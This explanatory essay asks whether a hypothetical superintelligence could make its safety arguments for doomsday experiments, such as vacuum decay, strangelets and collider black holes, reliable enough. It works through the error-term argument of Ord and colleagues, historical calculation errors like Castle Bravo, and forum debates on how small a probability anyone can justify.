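# Can a superintelligence's confidence in its physics make a doomsday experiment safe enough?

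## Doomsday experiments and how their safety is argued

A doomsday experiment is one that might destroy the Earth, or everything its effects can reach, if some physical hypothesis is true. The worry dates from the 1940s, when physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Since then it has mostly concerned particle colliders, which accelerate protons or atomic nuclei to nearly the speed of light and crash them together. Physicists have examined two colliders closely and concluded that neither posed a danger. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, began colliding protons in 2009.

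Each conclusion rests on a safety argument, the whole chain of theory, modelling and calculation used to conclude that an experiment is safe or to estimate its risk. A safety argument can contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is usually far larger than the tiny risk the argument estimates. Human physicists can reduce that chance only modestly. An artificial intelligence much better than they are at physics and mathematics could reduce it further, but whether it could do so enough for a doomsday experiment is an open question.

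### The three disasters

Vacuum decay would reach furthest. Empty space is a state of the fields that fill it, and this state may be metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances although a state of lower energy exists. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares it to a boulder at rest in a valley, with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. The boulder might cross by quantum tunnelling, a random jump through the hill, or an experiment might push it over the top. Something like the surface tension of a water drop would close up a small patch, or bubble, of space in the lower state. A large enough bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light, and inside it electrons and other particles would be so heavy that atoms could not exist. Banks's *Heretics of the False Vacuum* quotes the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia, who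 in 1980 called this "the ultimate ecological catastrophe" and calculated that the space inside the bubble would generally then collapse. Only the expansion of the universe would limit the damage, since sufficiently distant galaxies recede too fast for the bubble to catch them.

Strange matter would convert ordinary matter on contact. Protons and neutrons consist of two light kinds of quark, up and down. Matter that also contains a large share of the heavier strange quark might have less energy than ordinary nuclei, in which case a small lump of it, a strangelet, could be stable. A strangelet with positive charge, by far the more likely kind, would gather electrons around itself and remain harmless, like an unusual heavy atom. A negative one would attract an atomic nucleus and absorb it. That would make its charge positive, and it would capture electrons until the charge was negative again,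 then absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, traced the growth further. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth, and at five times that mass it would be larger than an atom and could absorb matter without electrical attraction. The planet might explode in a way that resembles a supernova and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius. Other bodies would be at risk only if a piece of strange matter fell into them.

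The remaining disaster is a black hole that consumes the Earth. Under ordinary gravity no existing collider could make one, but in some theories space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes strong enough at very short distances. Even then the hole should evaporate in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds, by the process that Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed for the sake of argument that the hole does not evaporate and that the Earth's gravity traps it. It would absorb particles that came close, settle towards the Earth's centre, and then draw in the surrounding rock and metal. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth at every uncertain step. The Earth would still last at least tens of thousands of years, and in many cases longer than the Sun, depending on the number and shape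 of the extra dimensions. The destruction would end with the Earth, and the Moon would keep orbiting the hole, which would have the Earth's mass.

### Arguments from theory and from natural precedent

One way to argue that an experiment is safe is to show that well-tested laws make the disaster impossible, or nearly so. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues did this for black holes under ordinary gravity in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A black hole forms when 2*GM*/*Rc*² reaches 1, where *M* is the mass inside a region of size *R*, *G* is Newton's constant and *c* is the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that the entire energy of a gold collision was concentrated in the smallest region the collision could define, ignored everything that would resist collapse, and got a value of 10⁻²².

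Jaffe and colleagues estimated how likely RHIC was to make a negatively charged strangelet. In collisions at lower energy, each further proton or neutron that sticks to a growing clump makes the clump about fifty times rarer. They assumed that each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. A negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would need about 22 strange quarks, so it should turn up about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which puts the chance of making one such strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The estimate is conservative because they assumed that every clump with the right ingredients turns into strange matter.

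The other kind of argument appeals to a natural precedent, a physically equivalent event in nature whose harmlessness is evidence that the experiment is safe. For colliders the precedent is the cosmic ray, a fast particle from space that strikes the atmosphere, a star or another particle. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) counts the precedents for the LHC, which was planned to produce about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two main detectors over its life. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, as many collisions as in about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes. With about 10¹¹ stars in our galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹ programmes,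 and astronomers see no sign that any of these collisions had large-scale consequences.

Numbers of that size support a safety argument only if the natural collisions are equivalent to those in the collider. When a cosmic ray hits a body at rest, whatever it creates flies onward at great speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and a new particle may come out nearly at rest. A fast black hole could pass through the Earth harmlessly, while a slow one might stay. Anyone relying on these numbers therefore has to show from theory that the difference in speed does not matter, or find a natural case without it.

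Physicists have disagreed about whether to base safety arguments mainly on theory or on observation. Dar and colleagues held that the theory of quarks was not good enough to settle whether stable strangelets exist, so they argued from observation, assuming the worst case wherever they had a choice. Jaffe and colleagues trusted theory more. They pointed out that anyone willing to assume strange enough physics can get around any limit drawn from cosmic rays, but that doing so doesn't make disaster more likely. They granted, however, that theory alone could not give a compelling limit on vacuum decay, and relied on cosmic rays for that case. Both sides had this choice only because collisions like those at RHIC happen in nature. The safety argument for an experiment without a natural counterpart would have to rest entirely on theory.

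### Probability, and why one in a billion can matter

Probability here means the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), because nobody can measure the risk of a doomsday experiment by running it many times and counting the disasters. Someone who knows more physics may therefore be justified in assigning a different probability. The laws of nature may already determine whether a given collision is harmless, in which case a risk of one in a billion measures how far the evidence falls short of showing that it is, rather than any randomness in the outcome.

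A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose a train ran on 100 days, 20 of them snowy, and was late on 10 of the snowy days and 8 of the others. The probability that it was late on a day picked at random is 18 in 100, but the probability that it was late given snow is 10 in 20. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that the figure in a scientific risk report is always conditional. This figure, the calculated risk, is the probability of disaster given that the report's argument is sound. The real risk also includes an error term, which comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

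Whether a tiny risk can sensibly be ignored depends on the size of the possible loss. Ord and colleagues observe that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire deserves no special study, while the same chance of a billion deaths does. Risk analysts commonly calculate expected deaths by multiplying the probability of an outcome by the number of deaths it would cause. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion risk of killing everyone comes to eight expected deaths, about as bad by this measure as an experiment certain to kill eight people. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) applied the measure to the main result of Dar and colleagues, that the risk from ten years of RHIC was below 2 × 10⁻⁸. That limit still allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The true risk may be far smaller, but Kent argued that the limit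 alone should not reassure anyone.

How small a risk would be acceptable is a matter of judgement, and recorded judgements differ widely. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the underlying physics, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up and that it greatly overstated the actual danger. Kent argued that a limit consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards would be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Counting the people who would otherwise live later lowers the limit by many more orders of magnitude, while a great benefit raises it, as the war did for Compton. If the limit is near Kent's, even a very small chance of a mistake in the safety argument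 could exceed it.

### A superintelligence in charge

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, including physics and mathematics. None exists, so claims about what one could know or prove rest on theory and on the trend in present systems. In the sharpest version of the problem, a single superintelligence runs the world. It decides which experiments take place and has the resources to build them, and no rival or regulator can stop it.

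Such a ruler might have reason to run an experiment that goes beyond anything that happens in nature. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) describes a possible one. If empty space is metastable, as current measurements suggest, triggering its decay would take about a thousand Higgs bosons (particles of the field whose value would change) packed into one tiny region. Their total energy would be about 500 joules, roughly the work of lifting a 50-kilogram weight by one metre. Cosmic rays collide in pairs, or perhaps occasionally a few at once near the objects that accelerate them. Strumia finds that many-particle collisions never occurred, so a machine that brought a thousand Higgs bosons together would have no natural precedent.

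Energy is a possible motive for building such a collider. In one case Strumia considers, the vacuum holds about 37 orders of magnitude more energy per unit volume than nuclear fuel, and he speculates about using intense beams on all sides to restrain a bubble while it releases some of that energy. He labels this wild speculation and does not claim that anyone could keep the bubble under control. The colliders required are far beyond present engineering, but they might not be beyond a superintelligence. AI systems already play a small part in this research, since Strumia prepared the 2026 update of his paper with help from the language models Claude and ChatGPT.

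The same system might also know far more physics than anyone does now. It might have calculated whether strange matter is stable, which Dar and colleagues could not do, and have a complete theory of the fields whose present values make atoms possible. Many experiments that look doubtful today could turn out to be plainly safe or plainly fatal. With no competitors, the system could also postpone an experiment for as long as the checking took.

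But a superintelligent ruler would be checking its own safety argument. People outside the groups that wrote the collider arguments read them, and some found gaps. Kent wanted future reviews to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Under a superintelligent ruler there may be no such expert. Humans could not follow the reasoning well enough to find a subtle fault, and any other machine that could would presumably answer to the ruler. Everyone's safety would then depend on how much the ruler is justified in trusting its own physics.

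The optimistic answer is that the chance that a safety argument is wrong can shrink without limit. The argument can fail through wrong laws, a wrong description of the situation under the right laws, or wrong mathematics. A superintelligence could work on all three with better theory, machine-checked proof and many separate derivations of the same result. On this view, if each round of work removes some of the remaining doubt and nothing ever halts the process, enough work will bring the risk below any chosen level.

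On the pessimistic answer, no amount of reasoning can reduce the error term below some minimum. A proof can show what follows from a set of laws, but only evidence can support the claim that those laws hold in the actual world, and that evidence comes from conditions somebody has observed. An experiment without precedent lies outside those conditions, where a law that no one has thought of could change the outcome. On this view, a greater mind would have fewer gaps in its knowledge of the laws, but it could not know that it had none.

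What the ruler should do depends on which of the two answers is right. If the error term can always shrink further, a dangerous-looking experiment needs more work before anyone runs it. If the error term has a floor above the risk that the stakes allow, the ruler should never run certain experiments, however good its physics becomes.

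## Why the chance of a mistake outweighs the calculated risk

Ord and colleagues (2008; journal version 2010) found that when the calculated risk is tiny, the error term usually makes up nearly all of the real risk.

### The formula and a worked example

Let X stand for the disaster and A for the claim that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of disaster is the sum of two products:

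P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(X|A) is the calculated risk, and P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound. The product on the right, the error term, is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X|not-A) may be well below 1.

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so any disagreement must be about the numbers put into it. Ord and colleagues need two claims about those numbers. The first is that the chance of a serious flaw in even a careful argument is far greater than one in a billion. Among a billion arguments that look sound, many would surely have hidden faults. The second is that if the argument is flawed, disaster is not so improbable that the error term becomes negligible.

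Their example starts from a report that puts the risk at 10⁻⁹. They suppose that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of following if it is:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the error term. Refining the calculation would barely help. If physicists improved it until it gave 10⁻¹⁵, the real risk would still be about one in a million. The same would be true if they concluded that the disaster is impossible, because they would have shown only that P(X|A) is zero, and the error term would not change.

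The correction hardly matters for larger risks. An error term of 1 in 100,000 turns a calculated risk of 10% into 10.001%, but doubles a calculated risk of 0.001%.

A natural objection is that uncertainty cuts both ways, since a flawed argument might have overstated the danger. Rearranging the formula shows when that would lower the estimate:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not-A) × [P(X|not-A) − P(X|A)]

Allowing for mistakes lowers the estimated risk only if disaster is less likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound. A calculated risk of one in a billion is already so close to zero that practically any value of P(X|not-A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, will be higher. Ord and colleagues accept that when the calculated risk is close to one, doubt about the argument should instead lower the estimate.

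In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) applied the same reasoning to courts deciding whether to halt an experiment. He concluded that a very low calculated probability is virtually meaningless because the chance of an error in deriving it is so much larger. This is slightly overstated, because the real risk cannot be low unless the calculated risk is also low. The calculation is therefore necessary, even though a low result is weak evidence of safety by itself.

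### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory (the general laws), its model (the description of a particular situation under those laws) and its calculations. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a theory of gravity from Newton or Einstein, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and then computes their paths. She has to choose what to leave out of the model, such as the asteroid's internal structure or the pull of the other planets.

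Neither the theory nor the model has to be exactly right. It has to be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for calculating the behaviour of electrons in an atom. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

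Strictly, the last factor should be the probability that the calculations are correct given T and M. Ord and colleagues simplify it by assuming that a calculation is equally likely to be correct whether or not the theory and model behind it are adequate. This is reasonable for arithmetic slips but only roughly true, because a more realistic model often needs a longer calculation with more chances for error.

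"Probing the Improbable" doesn't assume that errors of theory and errors of model are independent, and one of its examples shows why. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay. Leaving it out today would be a model error, but Kelvin's was an error of theory because nobody had yet discovered radioactive decay. The gap in the known laws caused the gap in his model, so it would be wrong to estimate the chances of the two kinds of error as if they were unrelated and multiply them.

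Removing one kind of error helps only up to a point. If each of the three factors is 0.999, P(A) is about 0.997, and the chance of a flaw is about 0.3%. Perfect calculations would lower that chance to about 0.2%, and only better physics or better modelling could reduce it further.

Mistakes of all three kinds can survive checking by competent people. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units and NASA's used metric ones. A search routine in the standard libraries of the Java programming language was in use for nine years before someone found that it failed on very large lists. A magnet unit for the LHC exploded during a test in 2007 because its American designers had overlooked what the director of their laboratory called a "very simple balance of forces". According to Johnson, the mistake also got through four engineering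 reviews.

### How often published arguments are wrong

Retractions give a rough measure of how often scientific arguments fail. In 2007 Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. On that basis, Ord and colleagues considered their own figure of 1 in 1,000 rather optimistic. They added that retractions set only a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract a flawed paper only if other scientists notice the flaw.

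Retraction is a poor gauge of honest error, however. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers indexed in PubMed between 1999 and 2022, or 6 in 10,000. That is almost ten times the raw rate from 2007. Biomedical reasoning is unlikely to have become ten times worse, so the rate must depend heavily on fraud and on how hard people look for problems. Ord and colleagues cited a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that only 27% of a more recent sample of about 12,650 retraction notices from many fields cite errors or unreliable results. Many of the others concern plagiarism, manipulated images or businesses that sell fake papers.

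Serious errors also occur outside medicine. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn papers from arXiv, a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that the largest category, with 6,018 papers, was those with critical errors such as a faulty proof or data analysis. The count depends on authors admitting their errors, so we can learn little from it about mistakes that nobody has noticed.

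Checking papers for mistakes gives much higher numbers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from the language model GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics or formulas. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one mistake that might change a result or mislead a reader. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they examined. The checker missed 40% of the errors planted as a test, so the true number may be higher. But most of the mistakes were minor, and AI researchers often hurry to meet conference deadlines, so the flaw rate for carefully reviewed safety reports should be well below 24%.

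To estimate the rate of calculation errors alone, Ord and colleagues used data from hospitals, where staff do simple sums with lives at stake. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and 15 to 40% of those errors concerned the dose, which gives a dosing error rate of about 1 to 2%. They assumed that risk analysts do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and settled on about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. The comparison is loose, because a physicist may have far more time than a nurse to check a calculation, and not every wrong dose comes from wrong arithmetic. But a safety argument has many steps. One of the RHIC papers has about 30, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

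Ord and colleagues allowed that physics might be more reliable than medicine. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) tested how well researchers in several fields judge their own uncertainty, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined stated uncertainty. If errors followed the usual bell curve and the stated uncertainties were right, the difference would exceed five times that uncertainty in about one in 1.8 million comparisons. It did so in 2.4% of comparisons in particle physics, or about one in 42, and in 2.0% in medical research.

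Some of these gaps come from influences nobody had thought of. For five years, physicists at CERN's previous large collider measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson without knowing that local trains were disturbing the machine. Current leaked from the electric railway, flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and altered the magnetic field. Bailey found that such disagreements happened tens of thousands of times more often than the bell curve predicts. That is a reason to be wary of very small probabilities, although a faulty measurement is not the same as a faulty safety argument.

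These data don't measure how often safety arguments for dangerous experiments fail, and such arguments are few and receive unusual scrutiny. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise rate. In the worked example, the error term exceeds the calculated risk until P(not-A) falls to about one in a million, and the data give no reason to think that human scientists can write arguments that reliable.

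### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

Physicists working on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos made two predictions in which a mistake could kill people. Their prediction about the atmosphere was right, but their prediction about the yield of a bomb was badly wrong. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Nielsen (2026) says he is glad the mistake was about the yield and not the atmosphere.

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe estimated that the chance was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not call ignition impossible before the first bomb test in July 1945 (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in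 a classified report in 1946.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which burning air would gain energy with the rate at which it would lose it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), which heats the gas. Electrons in the gas give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. They had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei and assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, but that the margin narrowed at high temperatures. They asked for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

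The measurements were made in the 1950s with an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for the purpose. They showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. This is better evidence for the argument than the atmosphere's survival, because nobody would have been left to record its ignition. Wiescher and Langanke also identify a reaction that the report omitted, in which neutrons from nuclear explosions convert nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Weapons tests had doubled the proportion of that carbon in the air by the 1960s. The model was incomplete but still adequate, because the omitted reaction made no difference to whether the air would ignite.

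The bad prediction was of the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

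Ord and colleagues treat Bravo as a model error and follow the usual explanation of it. In that explanation, the designers ignored the reactions of lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, and these reactions supplied most of the extra energy. Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), have since rejected this account in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They report that lithium-7 plays only a minor part in the yield in modern computer simulations. At their request, colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory checked this with separate software and got similar results.

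The lithium story was easy to believe because physicists had underestimated one lithium-7 reaction. Their figure for how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect the designers went wrong elsewhere, perhaps in describing how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Nielsen still gave the lithium explanation in 2026.

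Bravo is therefore a clear example of leading physicists getting a calculation wrong when they knew the stakes were high. The cause was probably a model error, but nobody knows which one. People at Los Alamos repeated the mistaken diagnosis for decades, although they knew the yield and had every reason to understand it, which is evidence of how errors persist.

The two calculations also had different goals. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed to show only that one rate exceeded another, and they had exaggerated the danger, so moderate errors would not have changed the answer. The designers of Bravo needed an accurate number. Collider safety arguments mostly resemble the ignition argument, which is a reason to trust them more than an ordinary prediction. But a wide margin protects much less reliably against a process that everyone has missed than against wrong values for the processes in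 the calculation.

### How small the error term has to be

Neither product in the formula can be negative, so the real risk is at least as large as the error term. Ord and colleagues turn this into a condition that any acceptable experiment must meet. Suppose that society will tolerate at most L expected deaths, and that the disaster would kill everyone. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the figure they used,

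6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X|not-A) × P(not-A) ≤ L

If society tolerates L expected deaths, dividing by the population gives an upper limit on the error term of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L. For 1,000 expected deaths, the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ with today's population of eight billion. An experiment within this limit may still be unacceptable, because the calculated risk adds to the error term and the limit doesn't account for future generations.

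The condition is hard to meet. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.015%. Ord and colleagues chose these values for illustration, but they thought it too bold to assume such a low chance of disaster without a substantial argument. The worked example, with both factors at 1 in 1,000, implies about 6,500 expected deaths and fails the condition. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year is far stricter. To meet it, a one-year experiment with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster given a flaw would need a safety argument with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong.

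Of course, Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake too. They accept this and work through a pessimistic case. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that people should take the reported risk of 10⁻⁹ at face value. There is then a 10% chance that the corrected figure of 10⁻⁶ is right, and the combined estimate is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still a hundred times the reported risk. To bring the estimate down to even twice the reported figure, a sceptic would have to be about 99.9% sure that the method is wrong. Strong doubt about the method therefore would not justify going back to the reported figure, but it could change a borderline decision. At 10⁻⁷, the expected deaths fall from 6,500 to about 650, which is within the limit of 1,000.

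### Three meanings of "floor"

Ord and colleagues argue that an experiment can be safe enough even though any argument for its safety might be wrong. The chance of error never reaches zero, but adding a second, independent argument reduces it, since both are less likely to be flawed than one alone, and a small enough remaining chance is acceptable. Whether that chance can always be made small enough depends on whether it has a floor, a word that can refer to several different limits.

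The chance of a flaw, P(not-A), has a floor if it cannot fall below some positive number. It would have one, for instance, if some fault in the known laws had at least a one-in-a-million chance of escaping every possible check.

A floor on the error term is a stronger claim than a floor on P(not-A), the chance of a flaw. The error term is P(not-A) multiplied by P(X|not-A), so it can be far smaller than P(not-A). Even if P(not-A) could never drop below one in a million, the error term would be only 10⁻¹⁵ if one flaw in a billion led to disaster. For the error term to have a floor, the product of the two probabilities must stay above some fixed positive number.

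There is a limit to how low a reasoner can justifiably put its own chance of error. A physicist's arguments might fail only once in a billion times, but someone who has checked a thousand of them without finding a mistake has no grounds for such a low figure. Another argument, B, might provide the grounds, but B could also be wrong. Suppose B gives P(not-A), the chance that the original argument fails, as 10⁻¹². If B has a one-in-a-million chance of being mistaken, and P(not-A) is 10⁻³ in that case, then the justified value of P(not-A) is about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times B's figure. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument at a higher level. A decision-maker has to act on justified belief, so this limit would matter even if its arguments were almost never wrong.

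The error term is never zero, but that does not imply any of these floors. Suppose each round of checking halves the remaining doubt. Twenty rounds then reduce it to less than a millionth of its original size, and 30 rounds to less than a billionth. The doubt never reaches zero, but enough rounds bring it below any positive number, so it has no positive floor.

Doubt can shrink with every round of work and still never fall below a certain level. Suppose the first round removes a quarter of the doubt, the next removes a ninth of what is left, the next a sixteenth, and so on through the square numbers. Every round helps, but more than half of the original doubt always remains. If the rounds instead remove a half, then a third, then a quarter of what is left, the doubt shrinks towards zero, but reducing it to a millionth of its original size takes 999,999 rounds. Anyone who expects enough work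 to bring the risk below any chosen level therefore has to show that the gains do not fade too fast and that there will be time for all the work.

Experimental physicists are familiar with both sorts of error. They can in principle make random error as small as they like by taking more data, but more data alone does not do the same for an error that comes from misunderstanding the instrument or the theory behind the measurement. Bailey adds that experimenters look for such errors by varying the conditions, but can never change all the equipment, methods, theory and people at once, so they can never be certain they have found every important one.

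Safety arguments have a similar weakness, because repeating a calculation makes an arithmetical slip less and less likely but doesn't change P(T), the chance that the theory is adequate. If the chance that the known laws are inadequate has a floor, so does the chance of a flaw, since an argument from inadequate laws is unsound even if its mathematics is correct. The error term also has a floor only if the experiment would have a substantial chance of causing a disaster when the laws fail in some unforeseen way.

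## How likely disaster is if the safety argument is wrong

A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, so the error term depends equally on the chance of a flaw and on P(X|not-A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call P(X|not-A) the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and simply assume a value of 1 in 1,000 in their worked example. If it were one in a million instead, the error term would be 10⁻⁹, no larger than the reported risk.

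### What to believe when an argument fails

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes that a person who finds an argument flawed should return to their prior probability, the one they held before hearing it. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. Someone who knows nothing else about the election would start at 50%, and only strong evidence should move them far from there. If the model turns out to have a bug, it is weak evidence, so they should move back towards 50%, even though the correct figure might conceivably be higher than the model's.

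By this rule, an argument that is 99% likely to be sound can lower the probability of a disaster by a factor of about 100 at most, however small a probability it gives. Alexander was answering people who had put the chance that the LHC would destroy the world at around 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays collide so often without harm. Their argument had a gap, since a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano reached the same conclusion with a different argument, so the first argument appears to have reached a true conclusion despite its flaw.

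The rule is only approximate. Replying to a comment on RobinZ's *The Prediction Hierarchy* (2010), a post about the same problem, Toby Ord noted that someone may be very confident in every part of a calculation except a minor correction. If they learn only that the calculation contains an error, they can still trust the result to be roughly right. RobinZ suggests keeping simpler estimates in reserve. An engineer might give a detailed simulation of a heat sink a 99% chance of being right, and a rough formula with wide error bars 99.99%. If the simulation fails, she should use the formula, and if that fails too, her general knowledge of heat sinks. Similarly, P(X|not-A) should come from the best estimate that doesn't rely on whatever has gone wrong.

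A flaw in the safety argument can also be a sign of danger, because every argument that a dangerous experiment is perfectly safe must be flawed, while only some arguments for harmless experiments are. Suppose a million experiments each have an argument that they are perfectly safe, but 1,000 of them would cause a disaster. The arguments for those 1,000 are all flawed. Suppose a tenth of the other arguments, or 99,900, are flawed too, and reviewers miss the flaw in 1% of flawed arguments. Unnoticed flaws then remain in the arguments for about 10 dangerous experiments and 999 harmless ones. The chance of disaster given an unnoticed flaw is therefore about 1%, ten times the prior of 1 in 1,000.

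### How small a probability anyone can justify

Much of the disagreement about P(X|not-A) comes from a wider dispute on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and writes about AI risk, argues in *Infinite Certainty* (2008) that anyone who is 99.9999% sure of something implies that they could make a million independent statements, all equally open to error, and be wrong about once. At one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, this would take about a year. Yudkowsky thinks people might manage 10,000 statements as certain as "2 + 2 = 4" with a single mistake, but he doubts they could do so with statements like "53 is a prime number" if each one needed a new method of checking.

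He had trouble applying this test to the LHC. In *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* (2008) he says he would much rather run the collider than press a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, so he must have thought the collider less dangerous. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as well founded as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He didn't know which judgement to give up.

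In *Advancing Certainty* (2010), the LessWrong member komponisto answered him by defending very small probabilities. Komponisto suspects that imagining a year spent talking misleads people, because a tired speaker would obviously slip. Since a probability measures the strength of the evidence, komponisto thinks it is better to imagine a computer that takes in a person's whole model of the world and the data from thousands of cases, then prints a verdict on each. Komponisto argues that anyone who thinks the model may be wrong needs a reason, and that the chance of its being wrong belongs inside the model. Komponisto doesn't accept old failures such as Lord Kelvin's as a sufficient reason, because scientists can find out what Kelvin got wrong and avoid it.

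That reply to the historical record is weak, because correcting Kelvin's mistake does nothing about mistakes that nobody has found yet. Kelvin could have made the same reply about his predecessors' errors. Drahflow, a commenter on the post, argued more concretely that someone who makes a random error in one calculation out of 100,000 should not assign probabilities below 1 in 100,000, though an AI might reasonably go lower if its hardware were good enough. Komponisto replied that a belief in such a lower limit needs justification like any other belief.

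As a general rule, Drahflow's limit is too strict. A reply to *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* gives a list of predictions. Each is that 20 binary digits in a file of random numbers will not match a particular pattern, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Anyone could make a million such predictions. A person's error rate limits how sure they can be that an argument is sound, but it limits how small P(X) can be only if an error would leave X with a substantial probability.

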